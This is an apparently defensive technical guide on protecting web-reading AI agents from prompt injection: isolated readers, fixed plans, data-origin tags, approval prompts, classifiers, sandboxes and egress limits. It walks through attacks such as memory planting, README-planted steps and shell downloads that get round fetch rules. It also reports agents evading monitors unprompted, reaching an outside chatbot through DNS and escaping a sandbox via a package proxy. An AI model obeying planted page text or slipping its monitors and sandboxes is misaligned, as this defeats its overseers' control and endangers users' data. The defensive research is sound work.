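Lockdown Mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, so turning it on in ChatGPT does not protect a developer's coding agent. Users of personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat, and are most likely to do so when they want live web access.

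How the mode treats connected apps depends on the account type. On personal and self-serve business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable apps, so administrators have to choose which ones to keep. OpenAI recommends against using any untrusted app, and against letting ChatGPT write through a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that no attacker could see the result. An administrator couldn't confirm this for a document shared with outside partners.

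OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. It suits people who handle sensitive data and can work without live pages, so it fits many internal company tasks better than it fits research.

### Choosing a rule for three agents

The right restriction depends on how many sites the agent needs and what it could leak. A research assistant has to read sites that nobody can list in advance, so an allowlist would defeat its purpose. But it can run without private data, and an address rule then protects the little it holds. For a team building its own agent, a rule like Anthropic's is easier to copy than OpenAI's, because the software only has to compare addresses with earlier text, while OpenAI's depends on a crawler. The team should adopt the Claude app's version and refuse links from fetched pages, even though the agent will then have to search for some sources it could have reached by following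 a link.

A coding agent usually needs only a few documentation and package sites, so an allowlist is practical. But the list has to apply to every program the agent runs. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack in which a site rejected the fetch tool's request and the agent downloaded the content with a shell command.

An internal company agent puts the most at risk if hijacked, and much of its work needs no public pages. Its replies can also cause fetches, because chat apps such as Slack and Telegram can automatically request a link to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that a hijacked agent can leak data by putting it in a link in its message. The app makes that request, so the agent's fetch rules don't apply, and an administrator has to turn previews off separately.

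| Agent | Restriction on addresses | Other settings it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant without private data | Only addresses that the user typed, that a search returned or that an independent crawler recorded | No memory or logins; a cap on fetches | Any page can bring in hostile text; the user's question can leak slowly through the choice of pages |
| Coding agent with a shell | An allowlist of exact hosts, with a check on every redirect | The same list for all programs; stored search results instead of live pages | Strangers can post on listed sites; data can leave through a listed service |
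| Internal company agent with private data | Company sites only, or stored copies where it needs public pages | No link previews; no changes through apps where outsiders could see them | Emails, documents and stored pages can carry instructions; the agent can misuse its internal tools |

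## Keeping fetched text from choosing the agent's actions

Address rules don't protect against hostile text on pages the agent is allowed to open. Other defences assume the agent will eventually read such text, and they limit what the text can make it do.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a product's price at three shops and email them the cheapest, and one of the shops is hostile. In an ordinary loop, the model reads a shop's page and then picks its next tool call, with the email tool available throughout. The hostile page might get the agent to do something the user never asked for, such as copying the email to a second address or forwarding an old message from the mailbox. Or the agent might do only what the user asked but give a wrong answer, because the page stated a false price or led the model to treat the other two shops as sold out.

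Piet and colleagues call the unrequested actions "control-flow hijacking" and the spoiled answer "outcome manipulation". Designers can do a lot about control-flow hijacking, but outcome manipulation is harder to prevent because the agent has to get each shop's price from the shop itself.

### Marking text as untrusted

The simplest defence, which researchers call spotlighting, is to mark the page's text. The software wraps the text in delimiters or encodes it, and the developer instructs the model not to obey any text marked this way.

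Marking fetched text guarantees nothing, because the model that reads the text still chooses the actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses agent defences with computer-checked proofs that assume the worst about the model's behaviour. On that assumption, an agent that relies on marking can leak data whatever marks the developer picks. The agent is safe if the model always honours the marks, but the proofs can't establish that it does.

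Test results for spotlighting are little more encouraging. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and plants attacks in the material that the agent's tools return. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With no attack present, the agent completed 63.5% of tasks without a defence and 59.9% with spotlighting. Attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time without a defence and 35.2% with spotlighting, so in this test it reduced task completion and gave no protection. Spotlighting may work better on newer models, though delimiters also made no difference in the *Silent Egress* experiment. Dongol also cites work in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve published defences, including spotlighting.

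### A separate reader without tools

In April 2023, Willison proposed a stronger design that splits the agent into two models. One receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads web pages, which are left to a second model that has no tools. A page can then affect the agent only through the second model's output, so the design's strength depends on what that output may contain.

When the model that reads a web page answers in ordinary prose, its answer can carry instructions from the page, as happened with ChatGPT. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes how ChatGPT passes web addresses to a second model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's stored memories. Tenable's researchers found that a page could get SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed. This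 let them plant memories and extract existing ones. They didn't need to own the page, because a comment on a news site or blog was enough. Tenable sent OpenAI the details on 30 December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed the problem when Tenable published the advisory. ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed since, but any product that passes free text from a model that reads web pages to a model with tools has the same weakness.

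The risk also depends on what else the reader can see. In one of Dongol's test cases, the reader sees the user's private notes as well as the untrusted text, so a hostile page can make it quote the notes in an answer that the agent then sends out. A reader that gets only the page and a narrow question has nothing private to quote.

For the price comparison, the answer can be limited to one number for each shop. A number can't contain an email address or a command, so the hostile shop can no longer use the answer to add a recipient. The shop can still report £79 for something it sells at £99. If the developer gives one reader all three pages, the shop can also falsify its rivals' prices, so each page should have its own reader.

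### AgentSys: isolated workers and structured answers

AgentSys, the system that Wen and colleagues built, applies this idea to an agent that still decides its steps as it goes. Each tool call works like this:

1. Before seeing any result, the main agent lists the fields it wants back and their types, such as a name and a price.
2. A temporary worker model receives the raw result in a fresh context window. It doesn't see the user's request or the conversation.
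3. The worker returns only the requested fields, and ordinary code checks the format.
4. The main agent reads the returned fields. The raw text disappears with the worker.

Workers may call tools of their own. Before a worker makes a call with outside effects, such as sending a message, a validator model reviews it. The validator receives the user's request and the list of calls so far, but none of the raw results. If it rejects the call, another model deletes anything in the raw result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

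Throwing away the raw text has a measurable purpose. In runs of four tool calls without a defence, attacks that arrived in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, against 15.4% for the second and 5.9% for the third. An early instruction stays in the context window and gets another chance at every later step. (The runs involve different tasks, so timing may not explain the whole difference.)

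Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are their AgentDojo results, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| Validator and cleaning, but no isolated workers | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolated workers only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
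| Isolated workers, with every result cleaned | 50.9% | 0.2% |

Isolation provides most of the protection. Cleaning every result stops slightly more attacks, but it also removes information the agent needs, so the agent fails about one in five of the tasks that the full system completes. The full system's completion rate is less than a percentage point higher than the undefended agent's, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement, and it used about four times as many tokens.

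Those attacks used a standard wording. When the researchers aimed attacks at the workers' return values and had another model refine them, the average success rate rose to 2.1%. The rate was 6.9% in banking and at most 1% in the other three settings.

The return values remain the weak point because some fields have to hold text. A product name can contain an instruction, and the main agent will read it. The format check is also looser than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests. It accepts any well-formed JSON, a standard format for structured data, and treats the requested fields as guidance for the worker. Code that rejects unexpected fields, wrong types and implausible lengths would be a simple improvement.

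The validator reviews only tools with outside effects. If the system classifies fetching as a query, the validator doesn't review it, and a hostile page can make the worker open an address the attacker chose. The worker is given little information, but this includes the earlier tool calls and their arguments, which could contain a customer's name or an account number.

### Fixing the plan before reading

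AgentSys lets the main agent choose new steps after seeing the workers' answers. A stricter agent makes its plan from the user's request alone and keeps to it. A planner model that never sees a page writes the steps, including branches for different situations. An interpreter, which is a simple program, then carries them out, and a reader model supplies values such as a price or the position of a button.

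The guarantee that no page can add a step holds only if the plan is precise enough for software to run. With a plan like "visit the shops and compare prices", another model has to work out the details while looking at the pages, and Piet and colleagues point out that this again lets fetched text choose the agent's actions.

Precise plans are hard to write for an agent that clicks on a screen, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had planners prepare for every situation they could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. A plan for AgentDojo needs about five tool calls. The plans in this study averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan never ran.

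They tested the plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Their main result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks, with a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28% of the tasks. A company that can't check five attempts and pick a successful one should expect a result closer to 28%.

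Fixed plans are also vulnerable if they branch on what a page shows, because the page's owner can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advert imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and landed on the attacker's site.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a benchmark of such attacks. Of 74 attack configurations, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the agent with a fixed plan. The fixed-plan agent ran without any rules about data, and the attacks were designed to stay inside its plan, so fixed plans may still help against other attacks. But the result shows that a plan containing a dangerous step needs further limits on that step.

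Their remedy, COBRA, sets those limits before the agent opens anything. Each branch gets a list of the sites it may contact and, where a description of the site is available, the operations and values it may use. Software then checks the outgoing web requests, because you can't tell from a click alone whether it will open a preview or submit a payment. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark and kept 97% of performance on harmless tasks. With the relevant protection switched off, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded. The same team designed the benchmark and the defence, which makes a perfect score less surprising, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four benchmarks by other researchers. It doesn't check whether the information on a page is true.

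### Compiling the task into a program

Piet and colleagues' compile-and-execute proposal avoids the screen. Instead of clicking, the agent calls named functions for each website, such as one that searches a catalogue or one that returns a product's reviews. A model uses the documentation for these functions to write a program for the user's task, and may test it on made-up data. Once the agent opens the first real page, nobody can change the program. For the price comparison, it might do the following:

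1. Request the product's price from each of the three shops.
2. Stop with an error if a reply isn't a number in the expected currency.
3. Select the lowest price.
4. Email that price and the shop's name to the user's own address.

If a shop gives its price only in a paragraph of text, the program can call a reader model to extract it. The reader has no tools, and the interpreter rejects an answer of the wrong type. The interpreter also does not run any code that appears during the task.

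The hostile shop now controls only one number. It can win the comparison with a false price, but it can't add a recipient, open the mailbox or alter the other shops' numbers. The program should take the shop's name from the user's request rather than from the page, or the shop could write part of the email. A person or a security tool can also inspect the whole program before it contacts any shop, which isn't possible when an agent chooses its steps as it runs.

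All this depends on who wrote the functions and their documentation. Piet and colleagues trust the website's operator, so their threat model excludes a hostile shop. Such a shop could attack before the program exists if it wrote the documentation that the planner reads. Even if the shop is honest, a developer might have a model build the functions by exploring the live site, where a planted review could get the model to add a hidden request to one of them. Every later program that used the function would inherit the request. Piet and colleagues therefore want developers to write the functions by hand or validate them before use.

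Nobody has measured how many tasks such an agent would complete. The researchers instead judged whether someone could write a program in advance for each of the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of shops, forums and other common sites. They concluded that 699 tasks (81%) needed no model while the program ran, and that the other 161 needed a reader model for some of the data. They found no task in which the agent had to change its plan after reading a page. Six annotators reached these judgements by discussion, without running an agent, and assumed that every website offers a complete set of functions.

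Real websites don't provide functions for every task an agent might need to do. Postmill, the forum software in WebArena, has 16 functions that outside programs can call, and they cover only 33% of its 129 tasks. Developers can fill the gaps with functions that operate the site through a browser, but these may break whenever the site changes.

Compiled programs also handle unexpected input poorly. If the user asks for "furnture", a program may search for exactly that and find nothing, while an ordinary agent would notice the typo and search again. But handing the task to an ordinary agent at that point would again allow hostile text to control the agent's actions. Piet and colleagues suggest that the program should stop and report the error, or that the model should write a new program from the error code and the user's clarification, without seeing the page. A third option is to let an ordinary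 agent take over after the user agrees, but restrict it to read-only functions or require approval for each change.

### Tracking where data came from

A fixed program can still do harm if its steps use hostile data. If the user had asked the agent to email the cheapest shop, the program would need that shop's address, and a hostile page could supply someone else's. To prevent this, data-origin tracking labels information by source and checks the labels before sensitive actions.

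The simplest version puts one label on the whole context window. Once the agent reads an untrusted page, the software disables, for the rest of the session, every tool that an attacker could misuse through a planted instruction. Saxton's home system does much the same. Dongol proved that, whatever the plan, this stops planted instructions from leaking any data that the task wouldn't reveal anyway. The proof assumes that each instruction triggers a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. This approach severely limits the price comparison. After reading the first shop's page, the agent would lose its email tool and also its fetch tool, since a web request can carry data out.

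CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, labels each value separately. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planner model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A reader model without tools extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

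Tags follow values through the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case where the reader takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address is still tagged as untrusted when the program tries to send a message to it, so a policy can block the message even if the address looks ordinary. In the price comparison, the policy accepts the recipient because it comes from the user. It also has to accept the untrusted price from the shop, because the task would be impossible with only trusted prices.

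Published accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.0% of tasks, against 63.5% without a defence, and used more than seven times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on the same benchmark as comparable to that of other agents. The choice of model probably explains much of the gap. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing any data, which is difficult for GPT-4o-mini, and Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planner mattered most in their tests. A team considering CaMeL should test it with the model it intends to use.

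The policies are the harder problem, because someone has to write them. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) examines CaMeL's AgentDojo rule for sending money, which requires the recipient to come from the user. The rule blocks a user's request to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the payee's details are in the bill. But it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a false price goes through.

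Private data can also escape through a program's choices. For example, a program might send an outsider "yes" or "no" depending on the reader's answer. Both words come from the program, so they pass the check, but the choice between them may reveal something private that the reader saw. Dongol proved that CaMeL's normal tags miss this. The proofs don't cover CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to catch it. In another of Dongol's cases, the tags kept the user's data safe whatever the reader did, but also blocked the reply the user wanted.

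CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a policy may stop an agent partway through a task. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it starts. This check can reject, for example, any plan that messages a recipient chosen by the reader model. The planner then gets a description of the fault and can try again.

Labels also tend to spread. A summary of an untrusted page is labeled untrusted, as is anything the agent infers from it, and eventually the agent can pass hardly any values to a sensitive tool. Piet and colleagues call this "taint explosion" and consider strict tracking impractical for many web tasks. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says the field still needs sound rules for deciding when to relax a label.

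According to *SoK* (2026), CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so the software shouldn't include notes the agent saved from the web when it passes that request to the planner.

### Tasks that require following a page

The main objection to these designs is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. Someone who says "install this program" expects the agent to open the installation guide and follow its steps. A planner that can't read the guide can't base its plan on those steps.

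Xiang and colleagues argue that this need is common. If a program calls an online service that has moved, the agent has to read the new documentation. An agent repairing failing software tests can't know its next step until it reads the error message. Planners can prepare branches for a few foreseeable failures, but not for everything debugging might turn up.

This seems to conflict with the finding that no WebArena task needs a new plan, but the benchmarks may explain the difference. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions, so a defence that fails all six loses little of its score. WebArena's tasks also take place on a few known sites. Neither benchmark measures how often a working programmer asks an agent to follow a guide. Piet and colleagues accept that their design can't handle a request such as "read my emails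 and complete all the action items", and would keep the ordinary loop for tasks that need it.

These are also the tasks where planted instructions work best. For *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 500 real README files, the guides that accompany software projects, and added steps that would send private data to an outsider. A commercial agent with control of a computer carried out the planted steps in up to 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed them. The researchers also tried 18 automatic detectors, and none was reliable without raising many false alarms. A planted step looks like the other steps, and the user has told the agent to follow them all.

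Xiang and colleagues suggest several ways to let an agent follow some instructions from web pages but not all. The agent could state each instruction it means to follow, and software could trace the wording to its source. Instructions from outside would need the user's approval. To reduce the number of approvals, the agent could declare before opening a page whether it expects to find instructions there. It would expect them on a library's "get started" page but not in a product review, so the software would reject any instructions found in the review. A separate model could also evaluate proposed changes to the plan using only a structured description of each change, without access to the page.

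These measures would protect the price comparison well, since a shop's page has no reason to contain instructions for the agent. They do much less for the installation guide. The agent would correctly declare that it expects instructions there, and the planted step would appear among the real ones. Approval helps only if the user can recognise a bad step, and Kao and colleagues' participants couldn't. Xiang and colleagues concede that no complete guarantee is possible when a model makes such judgements. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones harder to carry out.

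Developers can at least require new approval when a guide changes. Zingrillo and colleagues' COBRA records a digital fingerprint of each site or tool description that the user approves, and asks again if the description changes. The same check on an installation guide, or on a file like Moltbook's heartbeat instructions, would prevent the page's owner from sending new orders under an old approval. It wouldn't catch a harmful step in the approved version, so the user would still depend on sandboxes and other limits on what the agent's commands can reach.

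## Restricting what an agent may run and where it may connect

If a hostile page gets past the defences described so far, the agent will try to do something harmful. Whether it succeeds depends on the people and software around the model, and some of these controls are more reliable than others once the model has been fooled:

| Control | Who or what enforces it | Once a page has fooled the model |
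|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The user, reading a prompt | Works if the user recognises the danger |
| Automatic classifier | A second model | Works if the second model recognises the danger |
| Command allowlist | The agent's software, comparing text | Still applies, but a permitted program may run code that nobody has checked |
| Sandbox | The operating system or a virtual machine | Holds for every process inside it, barring flaws and exceptions |
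| Separate credentials | A proxy outside the sandbox, and the service that accepts the credential | The agent can't reveal the secret but can still use it |
| Egress control | A proxy or firewall outside the agent | Blocks unlisted destinations, but data can leave through listed ones |

### What users approve

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode to address approval fatigue, in which people who see many permission prompts stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, but reject 39% of the plans for a whole task that Claude Code shows them before it starts work.

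Anthropic also tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. An obviously dangerous command is also the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the testers or the classifier would do with a command that looks harmless.

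Prompts often make this hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects (some reports had both problems). In the paper's example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

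Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose showing the reviewer what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network and gives a model a short report of the files it changed and the connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. It can't undo anything that leaves the container, so the network has to be off. On a benchmark with the harm hidden inside ordinary project tools, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, against 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching harmless tasks. Each system attempted each task once.

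A person's attention is better spent on a few decisions with large consequences. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly finds in simulations of fatigue that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. Refusing one action may not stop an agent, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal.

### Command lists and downloads through the shell

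A list of permitted commands reduces the number of approval prompts. Claude Code's software checks the list, so a web page can't change the rules by persuading the model. But the software compares only the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a ban on commands beginning with "git push" misses the same operation written with an extra option between "git" and "push". A rule that permits a program that can launch other programs also permits anything the agent launches through it.

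Users' own rules are often much broader. As of June 2026, about 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write any program for it to run. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside.

Text matching also can't stop an agent from using a shell to get around a fetch tool's address rules. If the fetch tool may open only github.com, an agent with a shell can still download any other page with curl. If the administrator then bans curl, the agent can call it by its full path or download the page with a few lines of Python. The fetch tool's rules therefore need to be backed by a network limit that also covers the shell.

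### What auto mode's classifier receives and decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. File reads and edits inside the project usually go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, go to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on actions. In the first stage, a model quickly decides whether to allow an action, and errs towards blocking. If it decides to block, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

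The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so instructions on a web page can't reach it directly and the agent can't persuade it with a justification. If a page instructs the agent to post its access keys to an outside address, the classifier receives the tool call that would send the keys, but no user message requesting it. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent when the text looks like an attempt to take control.

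The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a detail in a reliable file or made it up, and it can't read a script that the agent has just downloaded. By contrast, the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool results and can look things up, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). This gives the reviewer more information but also exposes it to text from the page.

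By default, auto mode's classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside, running code straight from a download, and deleting cloud storage in bulk. It allows read-only web requests. After a block, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

In Anthropic's early tests, the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more context. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then found that the miss rate on a set of deliberately difficult attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

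Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs start in Manual mode, which denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

### No successes in 720 attempts

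Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Zero successes don't imply a zero success rate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

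For 720 independent attempts: 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

For 72 independent scenarios: 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%

The second figure is safer to plan with because ten attempts at one scenario repeat much the same text to the same model, so the last nine may add little information. Both bounds also depend on future attacks resembling the 72 scenarios, which the testers optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7.

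The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With auto mode's checks switched off, attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The OpenAI figures from the same evaluation are better evidence about automatic review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its automatic reviewer on. A reviewer can evidently stop many attacks that get past the main model, though OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

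### Rehberger's result in August 2026

On 26 August, 12 days after auto mode became the default, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in that mode. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent ran Rehberger's code on the user's computer. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five.

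Each of the agent's steps looked reasonable by itself, but together they caused harm. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated this as prompt injection, but called it a "confused environment attack" after accepting a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the site. A probe that looks for planted instructions is unlikely to detect such an attack, and so is a classifier that judges one action at a time.

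In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Out of context, a command to shut down a running program can look destructive. A team therefore shouldn't count on a compromised agent to stop a malicious program once it is running.

Five runs give a very rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs, and about 28% to 99% for four. Rehberger described his results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

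Even so, the difference from Anthropic's evaluation is too large to be due to chance. If the attack worked only 4% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in 1,000. The two tests measured different things, since Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of attacks and Rehberger built one attack specifically to defeat this product. Neither sample covers all possible attacks, so neither 0% nor 60% is a reliable estimate of the general risk of using auto mode.

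Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed and closed his report without treating it as a vulnerability. In his paraphrase, reported by The Next Web, auto mode is a convenience feature that relies on a "best-effort classifier", so it doesn't guarantee security. According to Crosley, Anthropic's position is that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of outgoing connections.

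Anthropic tightened auto mode in the following weeks. A release on 1 September stopped it from automatically approving several kinds of action, including requests for a cloud machine's credentials and attempts to evade network limits. The same release added a prompt before the agent first reads a file outside the project, and a setting that blocks such reads. As Crosley points out, Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. In its current guide to isolation, Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

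Agents can also evade a monitor when no attacker is involved. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation the monitor forbids. Given three tries, agents attempted to evade the monitor without being told to in up to 98% of cases, and succeeded in up to 88%.

### Sandboxes and the processes they miss

A sandbox restricts an agent without having to decide whether each action is sensible. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses macOS or Linux features to limit the files and network addresses that a shell command can reach. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. If a harmless-looking script tries to write to a forbidden folder, the operating system blocks the write, even if the model or the classifier had assessed the script as safe.

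The sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic lists several ways in which an administrator might expect more protection than it gives:

- Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone blocks those files.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it outside. In auto mode, the classifier makes that decision, so a strong control can give way to a weaker one.
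- The fetch tool, the file tools and many add-ons run outside the sandbox altogether.

Settings can close the first three gaps, but the last one needs a different boundary. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the fetch tool, but a domain that the user permanently approves for the fetch tool also becomes available to sandboxed shell commands. An administrator who maintains only one of these lists may therefore leave the other route open.

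The remedy is to run the whole agent in one isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, so that the same limits apply to the fetch tool, the shell and the add-ons. Containers share the host's kernel, and attackers have escaped from them through kernel flaws. University of Cambridge guidance on Docker Sandboxes, which are lightweight virtual machines, describes having a separate kernel as a materially stronger boundary.

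### Network rules for every process

Egress control has to cover all traffic leaving the enclosure. A firewall that allows only connections on a short list applies whichever program makes the request.

Administrators can overlook DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. A DNS lookup can carry information out even if the firewall blocks ordinary web traffic. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this about 12 minutes later. OpenAI responded with two layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access, and limited DNS lookups to an approved list. Crosley also mentions an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox through a package proxy, one of the few outside connections it was allowed to use.

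Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to allow a connection based on the site name that a program supplies, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach a blocked site by giving the name of an allowed one. Allowing a broad domain such as github.com, where anyone can open an account, gives a program a way to send data out even without a false name. An administrator who needs a stronger guarantee can install a proxy that decrypts and checks the traffic, but must then maintain the proxy and protect everything that passes through it.

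### Keeping credentials out of reach

An agent can do work that requires a password or access token without holding the credential itself. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder and have a proxy outside the sandbox replace it with the real token, only in requests to approved sites. A hijacked agent that searches every file it can read will then find no credentials that would work elsewhere. Similarly, in Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues more limited credentials for use inside.

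This prevents theft of the token but not its misuse. If the token allows its holder to delete a repository, a hijacked agent can send that request through the proxy. The token's permissions therefore matter as much as where it is stored. A token that can only propose changes to one repository limits the damage even when an outsider completely controls the agent, because GitHub enforces those permissions.

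The placeholder arrangement works only with a proxy that can read and alter encrypted requests. On a Mac, it works for environment variables but not for credential files. The sandbox blocks those files instead, so tools that depend on them stop working.

### A minimum configuration for reading the open web

A coding agent that can open any web address can also send the project's code to any address, so unrestricted browsing is incompatible with effective egress control. The simplest solution is to split the work between two agents. One browses freely in a sandbox that contains no private code or credentials, and the other writes the code with almost no network access. A product that reads stored copies of web pages can replace the first agent, provided its requests don't reach the sites themselves.

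| Setting | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|
| Run the whole coding agent in a disposable container or virtual machine with a copy of one project | Someone has to build and update the environment, and the agent can't use files elsewhere on the computer |
| Refuse all outgoing connections, including DNS lookups, except to the model provider and a few exact package and code hosts | Installations and tests fail until someone approves the hosts they need |
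| Do open-web research in a separate enclosure, or from stored pages | Someone has to pass the findings across, or accept pages that may be out of date |
| Keep credentials outside, with permission to propose changes but not to merge or deploy them | Someone has to issue and renew narrow tokens, and some tools won't work with them |
| Leave automatic review on | The reviewer sometimes blocks harmless actions and adds a short delay |
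| Require a person to read the finished changes before merging or deploying | The agent can't complete a release by itself |

The list of approved package hosts should be as short as possible, because each host can be used to bring in hostile code or send data out. The research agent's findings also remain untrusted, like any free text from a model that reads web pages.

Which programs fail depends on the type of enclosure. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work with Docker, and most database programs inside it can't connect even to an approved host. A virtual machine with its own copy of Docker avoids the Docker problem. Developers who run into such failures every day will be tempted to exempt the affected programs, but Anthropic warns that an exempted program runs with the user's full access.

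Rehberger's code could still have run in this configuration, but a firewall that didn't allow his server would have blocked the connection, and the code would have found no credentials to steal. The code could also have altered the copy of the project, so the person reviewing the changes needs to read all of them, including the build scripts and settings that reviewers often skip. A team that works only on public code can let one agent do both jobs, since the project contains no secrets. That agent still needs the enclosure and the narrow token. If its network access is open, an outsider could use it to attack other computers.

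## Protecting memory and scheduled tasks, and recovering after a takeover

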